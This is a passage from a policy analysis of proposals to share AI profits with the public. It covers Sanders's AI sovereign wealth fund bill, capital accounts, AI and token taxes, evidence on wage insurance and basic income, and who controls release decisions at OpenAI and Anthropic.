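Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It has not become law. The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, advanced robotics, or AI models that took at least 10^25 operations to train, so it applies to chipmakers such as Nvidia as well as frontier developers.

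Each company would have to issue enough new shares for the fund to own half of it. A company with 1,000 shares would issue 1,000 more and hand them to the Treasury, so someone who had owned 10% would then own 5%. The new shares would carry the same votes as the old ones. Anthropic's founders, who control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, would then control about 25%.

Under the bill, a company would also have to give the fund another share for each share it issues later, including shares for its staff, although Sanders's office describes the measure as a one-time tax. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $1 trillion, and the company raises $100 billion from new investors. The fund's stake would grow from $500 billion to $550 billion, and the earlier private owners' stake would shrink from $500 billion to $450 billion. OpenAI has promised to spend hundreds of billions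 of dollars on chips and data centres, so it would have a strong reason to borrow the money instead of selling shares.

Companies with other businesses, such as Google and Microsoft, would have 90 days to split off their AI businesses, and the fund would take half of what they split off. Ninety days is very little time to separate AI from products such as Google's search engine. Read literally, the bill would also make Microsoft give up its stake in OpenAI, because no firm with another line of business could hold an AI company.

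A seven-member commission within the Treasury would vote the fund's shares. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's approval, choosing four from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the House Speaker. No more than four members could belong to the same party. They would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in AI companies, or work for one within five years of leaving the commission.

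The commission would also choose company directors. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* quotes a New York Times article in which Sanders promised the public "equal representation" on each board, but the bill would let the commission fill as many seats as its votes can win. In a contested election the candidates with the most votes usually win, and many small shareholders do not vote, so an owner with half the votes could often fill every seat. These directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit.

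Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs, on direct payments and on needs such as health care, education and housing. Congress would have to approve the spending and decide how to divide it, so the direct payments would not be automatic.

### Capital accounts

In its June policy framework for the economy, Anthropic recommends "pre-distribution", which means giving people assets before the gains from AI arrive instead of taxing and transferring income afterwards. It would begin with individual accounts. Under a 2025 law, the US government puts $1,000 into a Trump account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic (2026) wants to make such accounts permanent and extend them to young adults and workers in occupations exposed to AI, then to everyone of working age. People could withdraw money to retrain or move, and the accounts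 could receive shares in AI companies.

Vice President JD Vance has also spoken in favour of pre-distribution over cash payments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. One advantage of individual accounts is that Congress would find it harder to divert money that people already own. But the accounts grow slowly and give their owners little say over AI companies. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $2,650 in twenty years. Someone who wanted to replace a $60,000 salary by withdrawing 4% a year would need $1.5 million. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would not cushion job losses that happen soon.

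Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the companies that have proposed an AI wealth fund, which overstates Anthropic's position. In the June framework, Anthropic mentions such funds only as a possible policy if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, and it is not yet ready to advocate any specific policy for that case.

### What the public would receive

The 5% offer would have been worth a one-time payment of about $125 to each of the 340 million US residents. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value each year, each person would get $5 a year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, promises more than $1,000 a year, based on a 5% payout from stakes in all the companies the bill covers. The table compares these figures with those for smaller groups of companies, using OpenAI's latest reported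 valuation of $1.25 trillion, Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion and Nvidia's $3.6 trillion.

| Public stake | Value of the stake | Value per resident | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 (4% payout) |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $184 | $7 (4% payout) |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $150 billion | $441 | $18 (4% payout) |
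| 50% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | $4,400 | $221 (5% payout) |
| 50% of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | $3.3 trillion | $9,700 | $485 (5% payout) |
| 50% of all covered companies, by Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,029 (5% payout) |

The fund would also need cash to make these payments. Under the bill, no payout can force the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Sanders's 5% payout comes to $350 billion a year. Private shareholders own the other half and would receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. That is about 2.7 times Nvidia's annual profit, which is $261 billion at its latest quarterly rate. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to internal projections reported by The Information and cited in Fortune (2026). The commission could sell shares to make up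 the difference, but the public would then lose the votes that come with them.

AI profits would have to grow enormously before dividends from a public stake could replace wages. Americans earn roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, or about $38,000 per resident. If the public owned half of the AI companies and received its share of every dollar of profit, the companies would need to earn $26 trillion a year, which is 100 times what Nvidia earns now and more than four-fifths of current US output. Profits that started at Nvidia's current level and grew by 50% a year would take more than eleven years to reach that amount. If the public owned only 5%, the companies would need to earn $260 trillion a year, more than twice what the world now produces.

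Paying each resident $12,000 a year is a more modest goal, but it would still require $8.2 trillion in annual profits if the public owned half of the AI companies, or $82 trillion if it owned 5%. People might need fewer dollars if AI made most goods cheaper. But if competition passed most of the gains on to the developers' customers, a fund that held only AI companies would miss them. The broad fund in OpenAI's paper would capture some of those gains through its shares in other firms. None of these plans would help workers abroad, because they cover only Americans.

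### Owner and regulator

A government that owns part of a company has a financial reason to regulate it lightly. When the 5% offer became public, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios. If a safety rule delayed a model and cut OpenAI's value by 10%, or $125 billion, a government with 5% of the shares would lose about $6 billion. With 50%, it would lose $62.5 billion, or $184 per resident, and voters counting on a dividend might object to the rule.

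Governments already have a milder version of this conflict because they tax profits. The US federal tax on corporate profits is 21%. A 5% stake would raise the government's share of those profits by about a fifth, but a 50% stake would nearly triple it. The conflict is therefore a weak objection to a small non-voting stake, as long as the officials who negotiate for the shares have no part in deciding whether a model is safe.

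Sanders would use public ownership to make the companies safer. His office says that Americans must be able to slow AI down, and the commission's directors could vote to delay a dangerous model even if this reduced profits. However, the bill forbids the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in ways that coordinate how they compete. A court might find that voting for a slowdown at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke this rule, but if the commission slowed only one of them, the other could take its customers.

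Public ownership could also let politicians direct the companies for their own ends. Suppose a president wants a developer to stop its models from refusing to track political opponents, and the president's party controls both houses of Congress. That party would submit all the lists of candidates, and four sympathetic commissioners would be enough to replace the company's directors. The limit on removing commissioners would not help much if the president had appointed all of them. Private owners can also abuse their power, but under the bill one president could gain control of several frontier developers at once.

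The United States has debated public ownership of company shares before. According to the Hoover Institution, the 1935 Social Security Act planned for a large pension reserve, which some policymakers wanted to invest in company shares. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported Social Security, feared that this would give Washington too much power over business. Congress allowed the reserve to hold only special government bonds, and within four years it had mostly given up on building a large reserve. Another risk is that a future Congress could raid an AI fund during a war or recession.

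Canada protects its public pension fund, which manages more than C$700 billion, from political interference. An independent process selects the fund's board for expertise, and the board chooses the managers and investments. Changing the law that governs the fund requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. An American fund could copy much of this. But control over AI companies is one of Sanders's two main goals, and the more a fund resembled Canada's, the less control it would have.

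### Falling share prices and lost investment

AI companies could turn out to be worth far less than investors now think. Sanders says the companies would bear any losses, because the government would have paid nothing for its shares. He is right about the purchase price, but people who relied on the dividend would still lose income. Alaska's dividend fell 60%, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. The same drop would cut Sanders's $1,029 dividend to about $411.

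If share prices fell because AI was disappointing, fewer people would have lost their jobs to it, so a smaller dividend would do less harm. It would be worse if AI replaced many workers but competition destroyed the developers' profits. A fund that owned only those developers would then shrink just as people needed it most, which is another reason to prefer a broad fund.

Fortune describes a public stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year as a bailout rather than a wealth fund. That description doesn't fit donated shares, because they bring the company no cash. Still, a government whose voters owned half of a failing company would be under pressure to rescue it. The Sanders bill bars the fund from rescuing companies, but Congress could pay for a rescue with other money.

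The effect on investment is a more serious problem for the bill. As the Hoover Institution points out, AI is not a natural resource like oil, and its value depends on private firms continuing to innovate. A levy on existing shares cannot undo past investments, but it can deter new investors, and this levy would also apply to every new share. The $200 million threshold makes the problem worse, because a company worth $4 billion with AI receipts of $199 million would lose half its shares to the fund if those receipts grew by 1%.

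Oil companies still invest in Norway, which taxes their profits at 78% but lets them deduct their investment costs. The state therefore in effect bears most of the cost as well as taking most of the profit. The Sanders bill would take half of the gains without paying for any of the investment. It would also take half of the gains of existing shareholders who are not oligarchs, including some of the largest public pension plans, which stand to profit from Anthropic according to Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*.

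### Gifts in place of taxes

OpenAI might give away shares to avoid a costlier outcome, such as a large levy. A 5% gift costs the owners a tenth as much as a 50% levy, so it is worth making if it reduces the chance of that levy by about ten percentage points. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that a 5% stake is either based on hype or far too small to cover the damage from AI.

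Shares donated by AI companies can still be worth accepting if the companies' motives are selfish, especially if Congress would otherwise do nothing. The danger is that the government might make commitments on tax or regulation in return. If it made none and published the terms, the public would gain the shares without giving anything up. But a gift from today's leading companies would not include shares in a company that later overtook them, whereas a general tax would apply to that company too.

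Critics of OpenAI's April paper had similar suspicions. Some called it a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune (2026). In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the fund's mechanisms are vague and that it would tie social programmes to the AI industry's success. He also contrasts the paper with OpenAI's lobbying against a California safety bill that contained similar ideas. Gardels is also wary of the company's motives, but considers the paper more visionary than anything politicians had produced.

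Salvaggio compares the fund to a mutual fund for generative AI, but it would also own companies in other industries. His complaint that the paper is vague is stronger. The paper's proposals for higher taxes on capital gains and AI profits count against the idea that OpenAI only wants to avoid tax, but they include no rates or amounts, so they commit the company to very little.

### Public opinion

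Most Americans support public ownership of half of AI companies' shares, at least when a pollster describes the idea briefly. In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about requiring AI companies to transfer half their stock to a publicly owned wealth fund, and 69% were in favour. Another version of the question named Sanders and described a law making companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Support for that version was lower, at 64%, though strong support was three points higher. Even with Sanders named, 48% of Republicans were in favour (Verasight, 2026).

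The version naming Sanders did not mention that the government would vote the shares or that existing shareholders would receive nothing for them. Support might fall if people heard about either. In a separate Verasight survey that month, people could select every AI policy they wanted from a list. Only 39.9% selected the most popular one, a tax that would pay for a dividend, according to *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026).

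Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* describes a third poll, in which 62% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats agreed that everyone should receive a direct financial benefit. Almost every group's first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. Only the youngest adults leaned towards public ownership and other longer-term measures, such as retraining.

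## Taxes on AI and income support for displaced workers

Most Americans seem to prefer cash payments to public ownership, but those payments would need a source of tax revenue that would hold up if wages fell. The United States does not have one yet. About three-quarters of its federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), and it taxes income from capital more lightly.

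### Why revenue could fall while output grows

Suppose a country produces $100 billion a year, of which workers receive $60 billion and owners of capital receive $40 billion. The government taxes wages at 25% and capital income at 15%, so it collects $15 billion from workers and $6 billion from owners, or $21 billion in all. AI then raises output to $120 billion, but wages fall to $20 billion while capital income rises to $100 billion. The government now collects $5 billion from workers and $15 billion from owners, or $20 billion in all. Its revenue has fallen by about 5% even though output has grown by 20%, and more people now need help.

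The shift from wages to capital income has to be large for revenue to fall. If wages fell only to $50 billion and output still reached $120 billion, revenue would rise to $23 billion. At these tax rates, revenue falls only if capital income rises by less than $1.67 for each dollar that workers lose.

Raising the tax on wages would eventually stop working. In the model in Korinek and Lockwood (2026), *Public finance in the age of AI*, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

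(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how much people cut back on taxed work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when capital receives 40% of income, but only 9.5% when capital receives 90%.

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate what lighter taxes on capital could cost the US government. They assume the government would collect 15% of the extra capital income from AI, whereas the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% on all their income. In their most extreme scenario, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than official projections, and all the gains go to capital owners in the richest fifth. After thirty years, federal debt would be 49 percentage points below the projected 175% of yearly output. If the richest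 fifth received the same gains partly as wages, debt would be 94 points below the projection.

Because capital is taxed more lightly than wages, the federal budget loses about half of the improvement AI would otherwise bring, but AI still helps the budget. Dynan and colleagues do not count the tax lost on displaced workers' wages, though this loss might be small if those workers earned little. Much of the improvement depends on Congress letting federal spending grow more slowly than the economy, which it has rarely done except during cuts in military spending after wars and brief periods of restraint.

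ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, rejects the premise that AI will shrink labour's share of income. It points out that the share stayed mostly between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, despite enormous technological change. This stability is a good reason not to abolish wage taxes now, but it is weaker evidence about AI that can also do the new jobs that technology creates, which is the case that worries Korinek and Lockwood.

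### What a government could tax

Korinek and Lockwood would tax economic rents heavily but mostly spare the normal return on capital, the return investors need to fund a project. If investors would build a data centre for an 8% return and it earns 20%, a government could take much of the extra 12 percentage points without stopping the project. In practice it is hard to tell which part is rent, because investors who expect most AI companies to fail may need a 20% return from the survivors to make up for the losses.

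| What the government taxes | Who probably bears the tax | How people could avoid it | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gains | People who sell assets that have risen in value | Keeping the assets until they die | Selling assets, and some saving |
| Corporate profits | Mostly shareholders, and partly workers and customers | Moving patents and profits to low-tax countries | Investment, unless firms can deduct its full cost |
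| Consumption | Consumers, including capital owners when they spend | Shopping abroad or hiding sales | Paid work, and buying services people could do themselves |
| Automated labour | Employers, then their customers | Starting a new firm with few staff | Replacing workers with machines |
| Compute | Data-centre owners, then AI users | Building data centres abroad | Developing and running AI |
| Tokens | AI users, or developers if they cannot raise prices | Running a model privately or misreporting its use | Using AI |

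A capital gains tax would reach those who gain most from AI, but slowly. A founder whose shares rise by $10 billion owes nothing until selling them, and under US law heirs owe no tax on gains made before they inherited. One proposal that Dynan and colleagues describe would end that rule for heirs and raise the top income and corporate tax rates. Higher rates would raise less revenue and deter more investment if other countries kept theirs low.

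A consumption tax is harder to escape by moving profits abroad, because it applies where people spend money. All 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, except the United States have a value-added tax, a type of consumption tax. But a shareholder who earns $1 billion and spends $50 million would pay a consumption tax on only a twentieth of that income, while a worker who spends everything they earn would pay it on all of their income. A government could offset this by using the revenue to pay everyone the same amount.

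Taxes on automated labour, often called robot taxes, require officials to identify which machines replaced people. If a call centre replaces 150 of its 200 staff with AI, officials can count the layoffs. A competitor that opens with 50 staff and the same AI has laid off nobody. Taxing it less would reward new firms for never hiring, but taxing it equally would require an estimate of how many people it might have employed. Cutting payroll taxes would avoid this problem and still reduce the advantage machines have over workers. Dynan and colleagues say that abolishing these taxes would make workers roughly 15% cheaper, but the government would have to find another way to fund Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health programmes for older people.

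Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing compute now to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would consider it only if AI systems came to use most of the economy's resources, leaving little human consumption to tax. In a simple version of that case, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and Anthropic would benefit if data centres were not taxed. However, the company had no input into the analysis, and many economists make the same argument about other kinds of capital.

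### How a token tax would work

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, describe how a government might collect a tax on tokens. It would charge a percentage of the price, so a 10% tax on $1 of tokens would bring in 10 cents. The cloud company that runs the model would check the amount in up to three steps:

1. It compares the developer's token count with independent records of use.
2. If it cannot confirm the count, it charges for the average number of tokens that such a model uses, with separate averages for different languages.
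3. If that fails too, the developer must let an outside auditor examine how the model produced its output.

The first two steps are unsolved technical problems, so a token tax today would have to rely on the third, which could expose trade secrets. A developer could cheat by dividing the same text into fewer tokens, substituting a cheaper model, or hiding tokens the model uses for reasoning. Google develops models and runs a cloud business, so it would audit itself under this plan.

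A tax based on price would make much of this unnecessary, because officials could tax the customer's bill as they do with other sales. They need an accurate token count only if the tax is a fixed sum per token. Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax would be steadier than a tax on computation, because a more efficient model does less computation to produce the same tokens. But the percentage tax they propose would raise less per token as prices fell. When the price of Anthropic's Mythos models dropped from $125 to $40 per million output tokens, a 10% tax would have fallen from $12.50 to $4.

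The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a fixed tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. A 50-cent tax would add just over 1% to the Mythos price but double the price of a model that costs 50 cents per million tokens. Cuban would exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own devices. Irwin and colleagues want to tax companies that run their own models, but those companies don't get a bill that could be taxed. To address this, Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that reports how owners use the chips, which would involve more surveillance than a sales tax usually does.

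Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else, as would Korinek and Lockwood. Otherwise, a manufacturer might pay tax on AI at every stage of production. But a law firm that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no token tax under this exemption. The government would collect a share of the firm's savings only through another tax, such as one on its profits or on the legal services it sells to the public.

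The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would tax AI use and create a Work Protection Administration inside the Department of Labor. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, says it will tax certain uses of AI, "especially when they lead to job cuts", according to Thomson Reuters.

A token tax would raise little at today's scale. A 10% tax on all of OpenAI's $50 billion in yearly revenue would raise $5 billion, or about $15 per US resident. The exemption for businesses would reduce that amount.

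### Anthropic's three tiers and OpenAI's ideas

Anthropic's June framework links its proposals to the US unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Anthropic's main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with workers changing jobs often | Capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, easier occupational licensing, and tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, help for the hardest-hit industries, and monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out |
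| Above historical peaks | Longer and broader income support, more public spending on jobs such as care and teaching, and research into new taxes and a basic income |

At 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives to slow the displacement of workers. These would have to cover every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors. Anthropic gives no example of such a rule, and a simple limit on layoffs would not stop employers from hiring fewer young people.

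Anthropic is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for the highest tier. It lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption, and AI use measured by tokens, compute or revenue, but gives no rates. It also does not say which historical peak in unemployment it means. If it means the US peak of about 25% in 1933, a country with 18% unemployment could be far beyond the second tier without reaching the third.

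Amodei has been less cautious than the company. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that he wants governments to consider taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains to fund a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share and that it has so far committed $200 million to research on economic policy and $150 million to a fellowship programme. These commitments together equal 0.02% of the company's value after its first day of trading.

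OpenAI's April paper suggests higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", corporate income and lasting profits from AI, and possibly on automated labour (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*). Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not reserve these taxes for record unemployment. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*, OpenAI also proposes benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, trials of a four-day week, and a safety net that expands automatically when disruption passes a set threshold. Anthropic's plan is more useful to a legislator drafting a benefits law, but OpenAI is more willing to discuss who should pay.

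### When wages fall but people keep their jobs

Automatic triggers can get money to people before Congress agrees on an emergency law. The unemployment rate is a convenient trigger because it is familiar and published every month, but it can fail to reflect the harm AI does. In the second of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, all the gains go to the richest fifth and nobody loses a job, so unemployment does not change. In the fourth, unemployment rises by two percentage points and another 4% of adults leave the labour force. Starting from 5%, the official rate would reach only 7%, well below the threshold for Anthropic's second tier.

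In the example based on Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall by 85% from their peak, but everyone can still find work at the lower wage, so an unemployment trigger would never take effect.

Anthropic recognises that pay and job quality could decline while people stay employed. It recommends watching wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of income, but sets no thresholds. A better trigger would include the typical earnings of all working-age adults, counting those without work as earning zero. This figure would fall if people lost their jobs, stopped looking for work or took large pay cuts. It would take longer to measure than unemployment, so a government could use either measure to start emergency benefits and use the earnings figure to set how long they last.

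The House bill has the same weakness, because its tax rate would rise with unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). The tax would stay low if AI cut wages without causing layoffs, and it would rise if a pandemic closed restaurants, even if AI hadn't caused those job losses.

### Evidence on wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference in wages when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. Until 2022, a US programme offered it to workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It paid half the difference for up to two years, subject to a cap. Someone who went from $45,000 a year to $37,000 would have received $4,000 a year.

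The age limit let researchers compare workers just old enough to qualify with those slightly too young. Dynan and colleagues report that Hyman, Kovak and Leive found eligibility substantially increased employment and earnings in the short run. Anthropic cites the same study as evidence that the programme paid for itself through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue.

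The Canadian evidence is less encouraging, and it comes from a randomised trial, which is usually more reliable. In the 1990s, the Earnings Supplement Project offered displaced workers three-quarters of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. The offer had only a small effect on employment. Anthropic acknowledges this result and a similarly weak one from Germany, so its case for wage insurance rests mainly on evidence about older American workers.

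Wage insurance also works only if there are other jobs to take. It could help a translator who becomes a teaching assistant, but not one who finds no work or who keeps the same job at half the pay. Unemployment insurance covers people without work, but US states usually pay only about half of the former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Anthropic cites evidence that longer benefits did little to discourage job searches during the Great Recession and the COVID-19 pandemic. But Dynan and colleagues cite other research finding that people search harder when their benefits are about to end.

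### Evidence on basic income

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped fund, ran one of the largest American trials of a similar payment. It gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000.

In results published in 2024, people who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their yearly income from other sources was about $1,500 lower, so the $12,000 a year in payments left them roughly $10,500 better off. Improvements in stress and mental health in the first year then faded, and the researchers found no clear gain in physical health. Dynan and colleagues, whose review includes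 a 2026 paper by the trial's lead economist, Eva Vivalt, describe the effects of such payments on work as modest to moderate.

These findings are evidence against the fear that most people would stop working. But the trial took place when jobs were available, and it was temporary, so people might respond differently to a permanent payment. If AI left too few jobs for everyone, it would also matter less that some people chose to work fewer hours.

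The trial could not test the taxes that a national programme would need. Paying $12,000 a year to each of the 340 million US residents would cost $4.1 trillion a year, about 800 times what a 10% tax on OpenAI's revenue would raise. A consumption tax of roughly 20% could cover this. If prices rose by the full amount of the tax, anyone who spent less than $60,000 a year before tax would gain more from the payment than they lost to the tax. For a family of four, the threshold would be $240,000. The poorest families could still end up worse off if the government cut their existing benefits.

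Money would not replace everything people get from work. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans about a future in which machines do almost all paid work. In that survey, 39% chose a guaranteed public job and 31% chose a universal payment. Care for children and older people could provide many such jobs, since it needs little equipment and demand is likely to grow.

### Taxes that lawmakers have passed

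Congress has not enacted a tax on tokens, compute or automated labour. According to *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (Fulton, 2026), the House bill dates only from August 2026, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a separate tax on the energy data centres use. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many more options for local, state and federal governments.

States have moved faster, mostly by taxing data centres. In April, Maine enacted a law that denies new data centres an exemption from property tax on business equipment (Bloomberg Tax, 2026). In June, Virginia's legislature approved a budget that taxes data centres' electricity use at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to July 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*). A data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts would owe about $9.6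 million a year. The budget also kept a sales tax exemption for data centres that state senators had wanted to repeal (Bloomberg Law, *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers*, 2026). At Virginia's basic sales tax rate of 5.3%, the exemption saves $53 million on $1 billion of equipment.

These taxes can help pay for roads, schools and power lines near data centres, but they do not depend on AI profits. A developer that doubled its prices would owe Virginia no additional tax, and it would owe the state nothing if it moved its computing elsewhere.

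Developers have been more specific about the help they want from government than about the tax they would pay. Anthropic has long campaigned for faster permits for data centres and power lines, and in October 2025 it proposed specific changes to federal environmental reviews. On tax, Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that Senator Mark Kelly has had a "number of conversations" with AI companies about his proposed fund for workers, but he has not said how much they would contribute or whether they would have to.

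## Who decides inside an AI company

If AI profits were taxed, AI companies would still make most decisions about the technology. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive and can dismiss them. Anyone who wants to overrule a chief executive needs legal power over the decision, the chief executive's job, or the seats on the board.

Suppose a developer has finished a model that is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs power grids. The company's safety staff want three more months to build safeguards, but the chief executive wants to release the model next week, before a competitor releases a similar one. The staff can object or resign, but whether anyone can stop the release depends on the company.

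### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

At OpenAI, the decision to release a model would start with Altman, the chief executive. A group of staff assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or a designated substitute decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, could then overrule Altman. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI confirmed this power in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General before its reorganisation that year. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. If Altman ignored the committee, the Foundation could replace the company's directors,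 and the new directors could dismiss him.

The Foundation has more control than its 26% stake would give it because it also holds a special class of shares with the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The company needs the Foundation's approval to sell itself, change its mission or issue most kinds of new shares that would vote on directors. However, the Foundation's board can give up the special shares.

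OpenAI first proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California could resist because they supervise charities. Under the memorandum, California's attorney general can meet Foundation directors twice a year and must get at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or mission. This gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. The memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot drop it on its own, as it could a voluntary principle.

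Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Many directors sit on both boards, so they would often be supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap it is hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

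The memorandum requires these directors to take yearly training on their separate duties, which is a weak remedy. It also requires that, within a year, at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board, which is a better one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain judged the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original plan.

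### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's earlier board also had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive. It dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also owned shares that they expected to sell soon, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety.

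The employees prevailed because OpenAI could not operate without them. Their stake in the company gave them a selfish reason to want Altman back, but that does not prove them wrong, since the board never gave them a convincing explanation. A board that wants to dismiss a popular chief executive needs reasons it can publish, a credible successor, and enough support from staff and the company's supplier of computing power.

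Halting a release should be easier than dismissing a chief executive. In the power-grid example, the staff would keep their jobs and the company would lose three months' sales of one model. The Foundation's committee might therefore be able to use its power in a case where the 2023 board would have failed. Employees could also lose influence as AI takes over more of a developer's research, because their leaving would do less damage. That would make it easier for a board to overrule them, but also for a chief executive to ignore them.

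### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, but it set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust with five seats for trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though Anthropic says it is consulted. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in 2026.

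The trust owns a single special share that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The founders also have a single special share, which gives them 50.1% of general votes and lets them elect the other three directors. Neither share carries a right to profits. If a majority of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their share follows the votes of public shareholders, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

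The trust's majority is less secure than it looks because one of its four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust tries to elect this director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

| Seats on Anthropic's board | Who fills them |
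|---|---|
| 3 | The founders |
| 3 | The trust |
| 1 | The trust, unless the nominating committee objects and employees vote against its choice |

Suppose the trustees want to delay the power-grid model and the founders do not. The trustees can replace three directors on their own, but they need a fourth vote for a majority. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, a founder and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL. If the committee sends the trust's choice to the employees, the employees will decide whether the trust gets its majority. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees might instead side with the trust, but OpenAI's experience suggests that they would be reluctant to oppose the founders.

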